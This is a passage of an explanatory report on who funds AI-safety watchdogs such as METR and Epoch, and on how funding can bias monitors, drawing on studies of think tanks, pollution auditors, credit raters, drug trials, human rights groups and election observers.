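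Most of the $2.879 billion total has little to do with watchdogs. Weiss-Blatt counts hundreds of groups, many of which campaign for strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. The gifts listed with amounts on Epoch's page, from 2022 to late 2026, add up to less than 2 percent of that total. The total is evidence that AI-risk donors have built a large movement, but it doesn't measure how much any particular monitor depends on them.

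### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Some of the people who pay for scrutiny of AI companies also own stakes in them. Such ties predate the current AI boom. Campos and Schiff write that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first groups to study the risk of human extinction from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to his group's lead donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

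Tallinn's case is the clearest today. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, from June 2026, names him among the early investors who stood to gain when the company sold shares to the public. The size of his current stake isn't public. A company going public in the United States generally has to name its directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5 percent, so its prospectus can leave out an early investor with a smaller stake.

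Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. A wiki is weak evidence for a sum that large. If the vehicle is a private foundation, its tax filing should eventually show whether the claim is correct, because foundations must list their investments.

The stake's value has probably changed a great deal since the $500 million estimate. Anthropic's valuation was $61.5 billion in March 2025 and about $1.1 trillion in November 2026. If the estimate dates from March 2025 and nobody has sold any shares, the stake could now be worth as much as $9 billion. It would be worth less if the estimate came later in 2025, or if Anthropic's sales of new shares have diluted it.

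Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that these ties had influenced Coefficient's grants.

Watchdogs often get money from donors whose wealth depends partly on the companies the watchdogs assess. The companies don't pay the watchdogs themselves, but there may be more money for scrutiny when the companies do well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations," comparing it to financial products whose value depends on the price of something else.

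That phrase goes too far as a description of past funding. Coefficient's grants so far have come mostly from the Facebook fortune Moskovitz made long before the AI boom, although Facebook's parent, Meta, is now an AI company that METR assesses. The phrase describes the coming funding much better.

That money is far more than Tallinn and Moskovitz have given. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, puts the holdings of Anthropic's seven co-founders at about $142 billion after the company listed on November 19, 2026. They have pledged 80 percent of their shares, about $114 billion, to charity, but Anthropic said in its filing that the pledges aren't legally binding.

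Anthropic has also promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, calculated that these shares would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. They would be worth about $55 billion at Quiroz-Gutierrez's valuation of $1.1 trillion, and $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion given in KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

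Watchdogs may get little money from this fund. Anthropic says its AI safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for workers whose jobs AI affects. Employees' donations seem more likely to reach watchdogs. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation-matching programs, and for some early employees the company added three dollars for every dollar they gave. A watchdog that accepted a gift matched at that rate would get three-quarters of the money from Anthropic itself.

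### Berger's $40 billion a year

Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that the new AI fortunes could add "in the ballpark of $40-ish billion dollars a year" to American philanthropy. He took the projection from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that the stock listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. Giving away 10 percent of that each year would come to about $37 billion. Berger compared the added giving to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would be less than a tenth of all US giving.

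The $40 billion is for every cause, from vaccines to animal welfare, and nobody knows what share would go to AI safety. If even 1 percent went to AI watchdogs, they would get $400 million a year, about eight times the total gifts Epoch has listed since 2022.

The projection also depends on both companies going public, donors keeping their promises, and the money being spent unusually fast. US foundations generally have to distribute only about 5 percent of their assets a year, and at that rate the total would be about half as large. By late November 2026, Anthropic had gone public and OpenAI had not.

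Share prices could matter even more. Anthropic's stock closed at around $97 on its first day and fell to about $85 by the next afternoon. That cut the value of the founders' pledges by roughly $16 billion, more than twice what Coefficient has ever given away. Watchdogs that hire staff because they expect money from such pledges could run short after a crash.

Something similar has already happened. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that AI safety lost about $32 million a year in grants when FTX collapsed in November 2022. AI shares would most likely fall sharply after a serious accident or a strict new law, when the public would most need outside scrutiny.

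### The donors' case

Berger argues that a group like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." Governments move slowly, and their AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Companies could pay for the work themselves, but he doesn't think they should be their own regulators. He adds that Coefficient backed AI safety about ten years ago, when most people found it strange, and he thinks events have proved Coefficient right.

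Epoch's page supports him, since it lists no gift with a stated amount above $600,000 apart from Coefficient's grants. METR's list is evidence against him, since it shows that Pew, Packard and the British government will pay for this kind of work. But METR grew out of a group that Open Philanthropy helped to fund, so safety-focused donors may have to take the first risk before others follow.

The donors have a good answer to the charge that they are looking after their own investments, because US law doesn't let a charity return the gains on a donated stake to the donor. If the report about Moskovitz and Tuna is right, a rise in Anthropic's share price doesn't make them richer through their donated stake. It does give the charity more to spend, which someone who cares about its work may want almost as much. The answer also doesn't apply to shares that a donor still owns, as Tallinn may, or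 to Anthropic's fund, which will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic.

The OpenAI Foundation is a harder case. It is a nonprofit, so nobody can take its gains as personal profit, and Berger says it works on some of the same AI problems as Coefficient. But it owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake Olson valued at about $130 billion, and can appoint OpenAI's board. A watchdog funded by the foundation would be taking money from the organization in charge of a company it watches.

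## How funding can shape a finding, and how much to discount it

Funders can influence what a monitor publishes without anyone lying. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, by Egeland and Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris, examined 45 of the world's top-ranked foreign policy think tanks for this influence. All 45 had taken money from companies that make nuclear weapons, from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence, or from both. Interviews with analysts and grant managers showed that outright censorship was rare but milder forms of influence were common. One analyst described how a major funder had intervened and had a whole project canceled.

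Because every think tank in the sample took such money, the study can't compare them with similar groups that didn't. It shows that many analysts feel the pressure, but not how different their reports would have been without it. Egeland and Pelopidas worry more about what the field as a whole ends up saying than about individual experts, and they don't claim that all funded experts do biased work.

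### Five routes from money to findings

Funding affects which questions a monitor asks. One interviewee said, "If you can control which questions are asked, you also control the discourse." The "selective gaze" of nuclear monitoring can arise this way. Readers can check for it by listing what a monitor has published over several years and looking for an obvious subject that is missing, especially one that groups with other funders cover. A gap is only a hint, since small groups can't cover everything.

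Funders also pick analysts who already agree with them. These analysts are sincere and would reach the same conclusions without the grant, but it lets them write more reports and hire more people. A statement that the funder had no influence on a report can therefore be true without ruling out this effect. The telltale sign is that the analysts held their position publicly before they got the grant and nobody on the staff disagrees with it.

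A funder's priorities can shift a monitor's alarm threshold, which is the probability of danger at which it warns the public. A sign of this is that monitors with similar evidence reach different verdicts. *Election Monitoring*, by Daxecker and Schneider, describes three organizations' verdicts on Kazakhstan's 2004 legislative elections. The Council of Europe and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported serious irregularities and condemned the process. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, took a much more favorable view. All three organizations belong to governments, but the same thing can happen to private monitors. The disagreement alone doesn't show whose threshold was unreasonable, or whether one mission ignored what it saw.

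Monitors leave some things unsaid to keep their funding. Most of the analysts Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed admitted that they had softened arguments or avoided topics so as not to offend a funder. Several feared that bold proposals for disarmament would scare donors away. A grant manager at a company involved in making nuclear weapon systems hoped that recipients would think twice before saying anything harmful to the company. "I'm not that interested in the research and analysis they produce," the manager added. Such omissions are hard to see from outside, but a project that a monitor announced and never published, or a ranking that leaves out one obvious company, can be a sign of them.

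Framing can change the impression that published results leave. A monitor could announce that China has built 320 new missile silos, or that analysts have seen no widespread loading of missiles into them. Both statements fit the evidence, but the first sounds more alarming. A reader can check for slanted framing by reading the results before the summary and asking whether the summary is more alarming or more reassuring than the results.

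It is often impossible to tell which route is at work. *No such thing as a free donation*, the academic article behind the think tank study, describes a project, funded by a military contractor, whose report recommended buying hardware the contractor sold. The contractor may have chosen analysts who already liked the hardware, the analysts may have left out competing products, or the hardware may have been the best available.

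### When a monitor should warn

Even a monitor that ignores its funders completely has to decide how much evidence justifies a warning. Suppose it thinks the probability of danger is p. If it warns and there is no danger, the false alarm costs F. If it stays silent and the danger is real, the miss costs M. Assume that correct warnings and correct silences cost nothing. The expected cost of warning is then (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of silence is p × M. The monitor should warn when silence would cost more:

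p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging gives the alarm threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the monitor should warn when danger is more likely than not. If a miss does nine times as much harm, the threshold drops to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent.

A sensible monitor will raise many false alarms at that threshold. About nine in ten of the warnings that barely meet it will turn out to be wrong, but the monitor will still have been right to issue them. People accept false alarms from smoke detectors because missing a fire would be much worse. So a list of a group's false alarms doesn't show that the group is biased or careless unless it also gives some idea of how much harm a miss would have done.

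Funding can change how much F and M matter to the monitor. A donor who worries about catastrophe may forgive a false alarm but not a missed disaster, which lowers the threshold. A company that could cut off access after an embarrassing false alarm raises it. If a miss originally counts nine times as much as a false alarm, and fear of losing access triples the weight of a false alarm, the threshold rises from 10 to 25 percent.

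A reader may have more or less to lose from a mistake than the monitor does. A government that would have to shut down an industry, for example, has more to lose from a false alarm than the group that raises it. A monitor can allow for this difference by publishing its probability estimate with the warning. A reader who knows that the monitor puts the danger at 15 percent can decide whether that is high enough to act on, without having to guess the monitor's threshold.

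### How much to discount a warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a warning should count. If 100 of 1,000 suspected dangers are real, a reader should give each a 10 percent chance of being real before hearing from anyone.

A neutral monitor warns about 80 percent of the 100 real dangers and 10 percent of the 900 unreal ones, which makes 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones. A warning therefore raises the probability that a danger is real from 10 percent to about 47 percent (80 out of 170). Slightly more than half of the warnings are false, even though the monitor is good at its job, because there are nine times as many unreal dangers as real ones.

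The table compares it with two others. An alarm-prone monitor catches nearly every real danger but also gives many false warnings, while a reluctant monitor warns only when it is very sure.

| Monitor | Warns if danger is real | Warns if danger is not real | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Alarm-prone | 95% | 40% | 21% | 1% |
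| Reluctant | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6% |

The alarm-prone monitor issues 95 correct warnings and 360 false ones, so its warning raises the probability of real danger only to 21 percent. Its silence is much more informative, because only five of the 545 cases in which it stays quiet are real dangers. The reluctant monitor issues 58 warnings, and 40 of them are correct. But it misses 60 real dangers, so its silence does little to rule out danger.

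How much a reader should discount a biased monitor's finding therefore depends on the direction of the bias and whether the finding agrees with it.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. A warning multiplies those odds by the monitor's rate of warning when the problem is real, divided by its rate when the problem isn't real. For the neutral monitor this ratio is 80 / 10, or 8, which gives odds of 8 to 9, or a 47 percent chance. The ratio is about 2.4 for the alarm-prone monitor and 20 for the reluctant one.

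When the ratio is 1, the finding carries no information. Some election observers come close to this. *Zombies Ahead* (Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) studies low-quality missions, often called shadow or zombie monitors, that are neither willing nor able to do the reporting expected of them. If such a mission would approve any election, its approval shouldn't affect anyone's judgment of the election.

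Some people go further and treat a message from a source they distrust as evidence for the opposite. Studies of voters have found that negative information about a candidate can strengthen support for that candidate. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows that this can be rational for a suspicious voter who knows that the source wants the other side to win. A weak criticism from a determined opponent may mean that there was nothing worse to find.

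That reasoning seldom applies to monitors. A warning lowers the probability of danger only if the monitor warns more often when there is no danger than when there is. Even the alarm-prone monitor in the table is far from doing that. Its warning still doubles the probability, so readers who dismiss such a group completely are ignoring useful evidence.

### When a second warning adds little

Suppose two neutral monitors warn of the same danger. If their errors are independent, each warning multiplies the odds by 8, so the two together raise the odds from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of about 88 percent. But if both rely on the same data and methods, so that they always make the same mistakes, the second warning leaves the probability at 47 percent, where it was after the first.

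Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the second monitor repeats the first half the time and makes its own judgment the other half. Two warnings then raise the probability to about 59 percent. The reader loses more than two-thirds of the benefit of a second opinion, even though the monitors share only half of their judgments.

A second monitor that is biased but has its own evidence can therefore be more useful than a neutral one that relies on the same evidence as the first. If the first monitor, which is neutral, has warned and an alarm-prone one independently agrees, the probability rises from 47 to 68 percent. If the alarm-prone monitor investigates and stays silent, the probability falls to 7 percent, lower than it was before the first warning.

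*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a related choice for political leaders. A leader can consult an adviser with similar aims, who may only repeat what is already known, and another who is more biased but better informed. Sometimes the leader does best to drop the like-minded adviser, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful. As in the arithmetic above, a source can be worth hearing despite its bias. But the advisers in the model choose what to say strategically, while the monitors in the table warn at fixed rates.

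### Why findings against interest persuade

A finding against interest is a conclusion unwelcome to those who fund the monitor or give it access. In the table, the most informative results are a warning from the reluctant monitor and silence from the alarm-prone one. Each goes against what the monitor usually does, so it probably took strong evidence to produce. The Fair Labor Association's report on overtime at Foxconn is an example, because Apple was paying the association dues.

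An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a bad plan in a way that a neutral adviser's can't. If a general who nearly always favors force advises against an attack, the president has good reason to stop and think. Myers (1998) makes this point about foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applying a broader argument that the political scientist Randall Calvert made in 1985.

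Chung and Harbaugh, in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, tested how people respond to such advice. Eighty business students at Indiana University played consultants and clients. Each consultant knew which of two projects would pay the client and recommended one. The client could accept a project or take a third option, which paid the consultant nothing.

When both projects paid the consultant equally, clients accepted roughly four in five recommendations. In another round, one project paid the consultant twice as much as the other, and the clients knew it. They accepted only 45 percent of recommendations for the better-paying project, but 77 percent for the other. They were right to be wary, because the rates of honest and dishonest advice that Chung and Harbaugh report imply that about 68 percent of recommendations for the better-paying project were correct, against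 82 percent for the other.

The experiment also shows a weakness in this kind of evidence. In another version, each consultant had an even chance of being biased, and clients couldn't tell who was. The biased consultants lied more. The unbiased ones often recommended the project that a biased consultant would have avoided, even when it was the wrong one, because clients found that advice more believable. By the same calculation, recommendations for either project were now correct about 65 percent of the time. Clients still accepted 72 percent of the recommendations that seemed to go against the consultant's interest and 52 percent of the others.

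A finding against a monitor's interest deserves extra weight only if the reader knows what that interest is. To appear impartial, a group suspected of alarmism has a reason to publish something reassuring, as does a group suspected of being too friendly with companies to criticize one. It also helps to ask whether the finding could have harmed the monitor, since small concessions carry little risk.

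Some monitors have funders and suppliers who want different things. A warning about a new AI model may please METR's donors but annoy the company that gave METR free access to the model. Almost any clear result will be against somebody's interest, so a reader has to judge whether METR would find it harder to lose its donors or its access to the company's models.

### What a biased expert can still convey

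A monitor that expects readers to discount what it publishes may exaggerate to compensate, and readers who expect this may discount even more. The table leaves this out because it treats a monitor's habits as fixed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out where this ends when an expert's claims cost nothing to make and the audience can't check them. The expert can still convey something useful, but only in rough categories. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the expert can convey.

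*Cheap talk and strategic communication* (Heller, 2026) gives a numerical example on a scale from 0 to 1, which can stand for a level of danger from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. Readers want their response to match the true level exactly, while the monitor wants them to respond as if the danger were five points higher.

If readers believed exact figures, a monitor with a reason to exaggerate would add, say, five points to each one. Readers would learn to subtract five, the monitor would then add ten, and exact figures would soon be useless. Broad categories are more reliable because the monitor can exaggerate only by moving a result into another category, which may overstate it more than the monitor wants.

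With a five-point bias, the most informative arrangement has three categories:

- Low: 0 to 13
- Medium: 13 to 47
- High: 47 to 100

Readers who hear "low" respond at the middle of that range, which is about 7, and readers who hear "medium" respond at 30. Suppose the true level is 10 and the monitor wants a response of 15. Reporting "low" produces a response about 8 points too low, and reporting "medium" produces one 15 points too high, so the monitor truthfully reports "low". The two reports are equally good for the monitor only at the boundary between the ranges, where the true level is about 13 and the monitor wants a response of about 18.

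With a bias of five points, each category is 20 points wider than the one below it, which is four times the bias. With a bias of ten points, there are only two categories, 0 to 30 and 30 to 100, and at 25 points the monitor can't convey anything.

A monitor that leans toward alarm can be fairly precise about small dangers but only vague about large ones. When it calls a danger high, the true level could be anything from moderate to extreme, so its distinction between "severe" and "catastrophic" means little. The reverse is true of a monitor that leans toward reassurance.

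Readers can still learn a lot from a biased monitor. Heller's figures imply that with a five-point bias, readers' typical error is about 13 points, compared with 29 if they heard nothing. Most monitors can inform readers better than the model allows, because they can publish evidence. For example, anyone with the skill and a few hundred dollars can check a claim about silos near Hami. The model's limit applies mainly to claims readers can't check, such as a judgment about how worrying the silos are, or the result of a test on an AI model that only the company and the evaluator can use.

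### How NGOs earn credibility

Nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) know that people may doubt them, and they work to overcome that doubt. *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs*, edited by Peter Gourevitch, David Lake and Janice Gross Stein, collects case studies of how they do this. In its opening chapter, *Beyond virtue*, Gourevitch and Lake (2012) start from the fact that people mostly rely on NGOs' own reports to judge their work. Few shoppers, for example, will ever visit the workshop where someone wove their rug. Gourevitch and Lake think most NGOs deserve their good reputation, but many have grown into large organizations with interests of their own, and audiences know it.

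According to the book's conclusion, *Credibility and compromises* (2012), nearly all the NGOs in the case studies appealed to values they shared with their audience, set up independent governing bodies, and opened their finances to some scrutiny. Some also became more professional and joined networks of similar groups. Islamic Relief, a humanitarian charity, did so after September 2001, when Western governments worried that its money might be reaching terrorists.

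Rugmark certified rugs as free of child labor, and buyers couldn't easily tell whether its inspections worked. It also built schools, which took money and effort that the organizers of a sham label would be less likely to spend. Kaleen, a rival label with ties to manufacturers, had trouble winning over consumers.

All of these methods can raise a monitor's credibility without making its reports more accurate, but some should reassure a careful reader more than others. An independent board can protect an analyst whose report upsets a donor, so it may reduce false alarms or misses. A school shows that Rugmark cared about children, but a committed inspector can still miss a child at a loom. Shared values should reassure least, because people tend to trust those who agree with them, accurate or not.

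Openness may not raise trust. Keating and Thrandardottir argue in *Challenging the accountability agenda* that people have assumed, without much examination, that accountability measures make NGOs more trusted. They also argue that such measures could do harm. A monitor that publishes its funders and its mistakes gives critics material that a secretive rival withholds. Readers who punish it for publishing them will encourage other monitors to stay secretive.

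### When nobody knows the rates

One objection to the Bayesian approach is that outsiders rarely know how often a monitor warns when a danger is real and when it isn't. Nobody publishes these rates as figures like 80 or 10 percent, and for many dangers nobody ever finds out which warnings were right. Using invented numbers could make a prejudice look like the result of a calculation.

The objection is a good reason to distrust exact answers, but a reader who refuses to estimate still relies on an estimate, usually a bad one. Someone who accepts every warning is assuming that the monitor almost never raises false alarms, and someone who ignores every warning is assuming that its findings have nothing to do with the facts.

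Readers can often decide whether to act on a warning without knowing whether the monitor is neutral or alarm-prone. If it could be either, its warning leaves the probability somewhere between 21 and 47 percent. The threshold formula applies to readers as well as monitors, with F now the harm from acting needlessly and M the harm from failing to act. If failing to act would be nine times as harmful as acting needlessly, the reader's threshold is 10 percent, and they should act whichever kind of monitor it is. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent and the warning isn't enough in either case. The uncertainty about the monitor matters only when the reader's threshold lies between 21 and 47 percent, and then it is worth examining the evidence or finding an independent monitor.

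A reader who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely can also combine them, which gives 28 percent. That is lower than the midpoint of 34 because the alarm-prone monitor warns much more often. One warning therefore raises the chance that the monitor is alarm-prone from 50 to 73 percent.

A monitor's past warnings can narrow the range for how much to discount its findings when events have shown whether those warnings were right. The Iranian exile group was right about Natanz and wrong about the Tehran basement. Two cases are too few to give a rate, but they are enough to rule out both blind trust and complete dismissal. Dangers that have never happened, such as losing control of an advanced AI system, are harder because no monitor has a record of predicting them. Readers can instead check a monitor's smaller claims, such as what it expected the next model to be able to do, but a monitor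 could be very good at those and still be wrong about the catastrophe.

The starting probability may be even harder to estimate than the monitor's habits, and it matters as much. If a reader starts at 1 percent instead of 10, the neutral monitor's warning raises the probability to only about 7 percent. Two people can agree about a monitor's reliability and still disagree about whether to act on its warning, because they started with different estimates of the danger.

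## What studies of auditors, raters and observers found

Outsiders can rarely tell how much a payment changed a finding, because they don't know what the monitor would have published without it. In a few older trades, researchers have found ways to estimate the effect, such as randomly changing who pays or following a company that switched from one kind of customer to another. Their evidence is strongest where the party being judged pays the judge, and there is much less of it for monitors funded by donations.

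### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to get a pollution audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the factory neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

The old system had sensible rules. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and it could lose its certificate for filing false reports. But hardly anyone checked the reports, and the regulator, the auditors and the factories all considered them unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements.

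The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of about $900.
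- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter got $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

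| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The figures also imply that auditors reported at most 35 percent of violations under the old system, slightly worse than the reluctant monitor in the earlier example, and up to 86 percent under the new one.

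Auditors in the old system tended to falsify readings so that they fell just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73 percent of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The auditors presumably chose narrow passes because very low readings would have attracted more attention. A cluster of results just inside a limit is suspicious in other inspection reports too.

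Nine firms worked in both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the result isn't explained by more honest auditors joining the new system.

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Two findings suggest that incentive pay and back-checks each helped. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as accuracy affected their pay, and audit firms in the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of the plants they audited. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without monitoring, since auditors could have kept the money or passed some of it back to the factory. The experiment is therefore good evidence for proposals to pay AI evaluators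 from a pool if someone also assigns the evaluators and checks their work, but it provides little evidence about a pool alone.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the entire legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were real.

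Accurate reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was ready to act on them. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases where the plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where the plant was less than 50 percent over.

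### Standard and Poor's in 1974

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, but its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P), which rated the same bonds, kept charging investors until 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but they rose and the gap disappeared once issuers began to pay in 1974. They rose only for bonds that gave S&P more reason to be generous, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality and its issuer had more to gain from a higher rating. If S&P had only changed its methods, its ratings of other bonds would probably have risen too.

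The comparison can't show which ratings were right, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 and about right afterward. It also covers only one switch by one company. Two later studies that Duflo and colleagues summarize help with both problems. Griffin and Tang compared the judgments of two teams within one agency that rated collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

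There is a reasonable case for letting issuers pay for their own credit ratings. *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, concludes that ratings paid for by issuers give a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or governments. The institute points out that even among mortgage securities in the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

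That is evidence that the agencies could rank securities correctly, but not that their grades were right. If an agency rates every bond two grades too high, the ranking stays correct, but an investor who trusts the top grade can lose money. The institute's argument is stronger when it compares issuer payment with the alternatives, because those have conflicts of interest too. An investor who already owns a bond, for instance, doesn't want it downgraded.

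### Drug companies and their trials

A company that sponsors a trial of its own drug is paying for evidence that regulators and doctors will judge later, so the sponsorship can influence their judgment only through the research.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review for Cochrane, collected 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research* gives the main results. Company-sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable conclusion. If 60 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that a drug worked, about 76 of every 100 company-sponsored ones would. The two groups showed no apparent difference in reports of harmful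 side effects.

Conclusions also matched results about 17 percent less often in the sponsored studies, although this figure comes from only six papers. Some of the bias therefore seems to come from how researchers frame their results.

The rest is harder for a reader to catch. Lundh and colleagues found that the standard checks for bias in a trial's design couldn't explain the difference. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's in an otherwise well-run trial. A careful reviewer would find little wrong with how the trial was done, because the problem is the choice of comparison. But some of the difference may not be bias. Companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs that already look promising, and those drugs should do better.

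The review shows how often sponsored studies come out favorably better than it shows how much they exaggerate. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 of the papers reported the size of a treatment's effect, but that their results varied and couldn't be combined. The evidence is also getting old, because the last searches for this update, which also appears in a journal version by Lundh and colleagues, were in June 2015.

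### Amnesty International and other campaigners

Amnesty International depends largely on donations from the public, and the governments it criticizes are not its customers. Terrible abuses attract attention and support, so Amnesty might gain by making a government look worse than it is, which is the opposite of an auditor's temptation to make a client look better.

Hill, Moore and Mukherjee (2013), in *Information Politics Versus Organizational Incentives*, asked when Amnesty International would give in to the temptation to exaggerate. They expected the temptation to be greatest when a country was in the news, because Amnesty would need to comment even if its information was poor. They expected less exaggeration where many local human rights groups could supply good information, and where leaders needed the support of a larger share of those with a say in choosing them.

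Nobody can observe exaggeration directly, so the study estimated it with a statistical model. In effect, the model assumes that a severe allegation can result from either severe abuse or exaggeration, and uses conditions such as news coverage to estimate how likely exaggeration is. The results fitted the expected pattern, but Amnesty rarely exaggerated. It seems to have cared more about its reputation for accuracy than about attention.

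This is encouraging evidence about monitors whose supporters respond to bad news, but it depends on the model, which could miss exaggeration that happens for reasons it leaves out. It also tests the influence of news coverage, and monitors might find it harder to resist a single large donor who wants alarming findings and could withdraw half the budget.

Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) counted Amnesty's background reports and press releases on 148 countries from 1986 to 2000, and tested what predicted how many each country received. Abuses predicted the number, but so did the country's power and how much media attention it got. Ranking governments by how much Amnesty published about them would therefore give a distorted picture of which were most abusive.

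*The Politics of Naming and Shaming*, an Emory University dissertation, covers over 90 human rights groups and nearly 40,000 reports. Groups that worked indirectly, without engaging governments themselves, criticized harshly. They tended to write too much about countries with fairly good records and too little about some with bad ones, because they had far more information from places with strong civil societies. Groups that dealt directly with governments concentrated on the worst countries but were less likely to criticize them harshly. They may have held back to keep their access or because they sincerely believed quiet pressure works better, and it is difficult to tell which from the reports.

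### Election observers

Election observers answer to donors or member governments. In *D-Minus Elections*, Kelley (2009) analyzed 591 observer missions and found that some endorsed badly flawed elections. Even after Kelley controlled as far as possible for the severity of irregularities, the verdicts reflected the interests of the observers' member states or donors. They also reflected fears of setting off violence and hopes of encouraging a young democracy, so a lenient verdict doesn't always mean the observers were protecting a funder.

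Kelley's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2012) draws on data about 1,324 national elections from 1975 to 2004, about a third of which had observers. Small nongovernmental groups were more likely to criticize freely than large organizations of governments. Regional organizations with more undemocratic members were less neutral. For example, the Electoral Institute of South Africa and the Commonwealth Secretariat strongly criticized Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, while ECOWAS, a group of West African governments, praised it.

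Kelley found many cases in which election observers were too lenient, and no evidence that any had invented fraud. So when observers disagree, the harshest verdict is usually the most credible. This rule is useful for elections, where the pressure is toward leniency, but it would be a poor one for monitors whose funders prefer bad news.

Even good observers fail to criticize many problematic elections. Kelley classed an organization as high quality if it criticized at least half of the elections that other observers or the US State Department considered highly problematic. Eight organizations met that standard, including the Carter Center and the European Parliament. The State Department is an imperfect benchmark because it is also an interested party.

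Elections with high-quality observers were acceptable 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent with low-quality observers and 48 percent with none. High-quality observers may have improved the elections, or they may have gone more often to countries where elections would have been better anyway. Kelley writes that donors and member states often decide where missions go, even though the staff know more about each country's needs. This is the clearest sign in these studies that payers steer what monitors look at.

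Payers can also make it awkward to report failure. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe both supervised and judged Bosnia's 1996 election. Kelley argues that when an organization has spent heavily on an election, its donors or members may expect results, and condemning the election would suggest that they had wasted their money.

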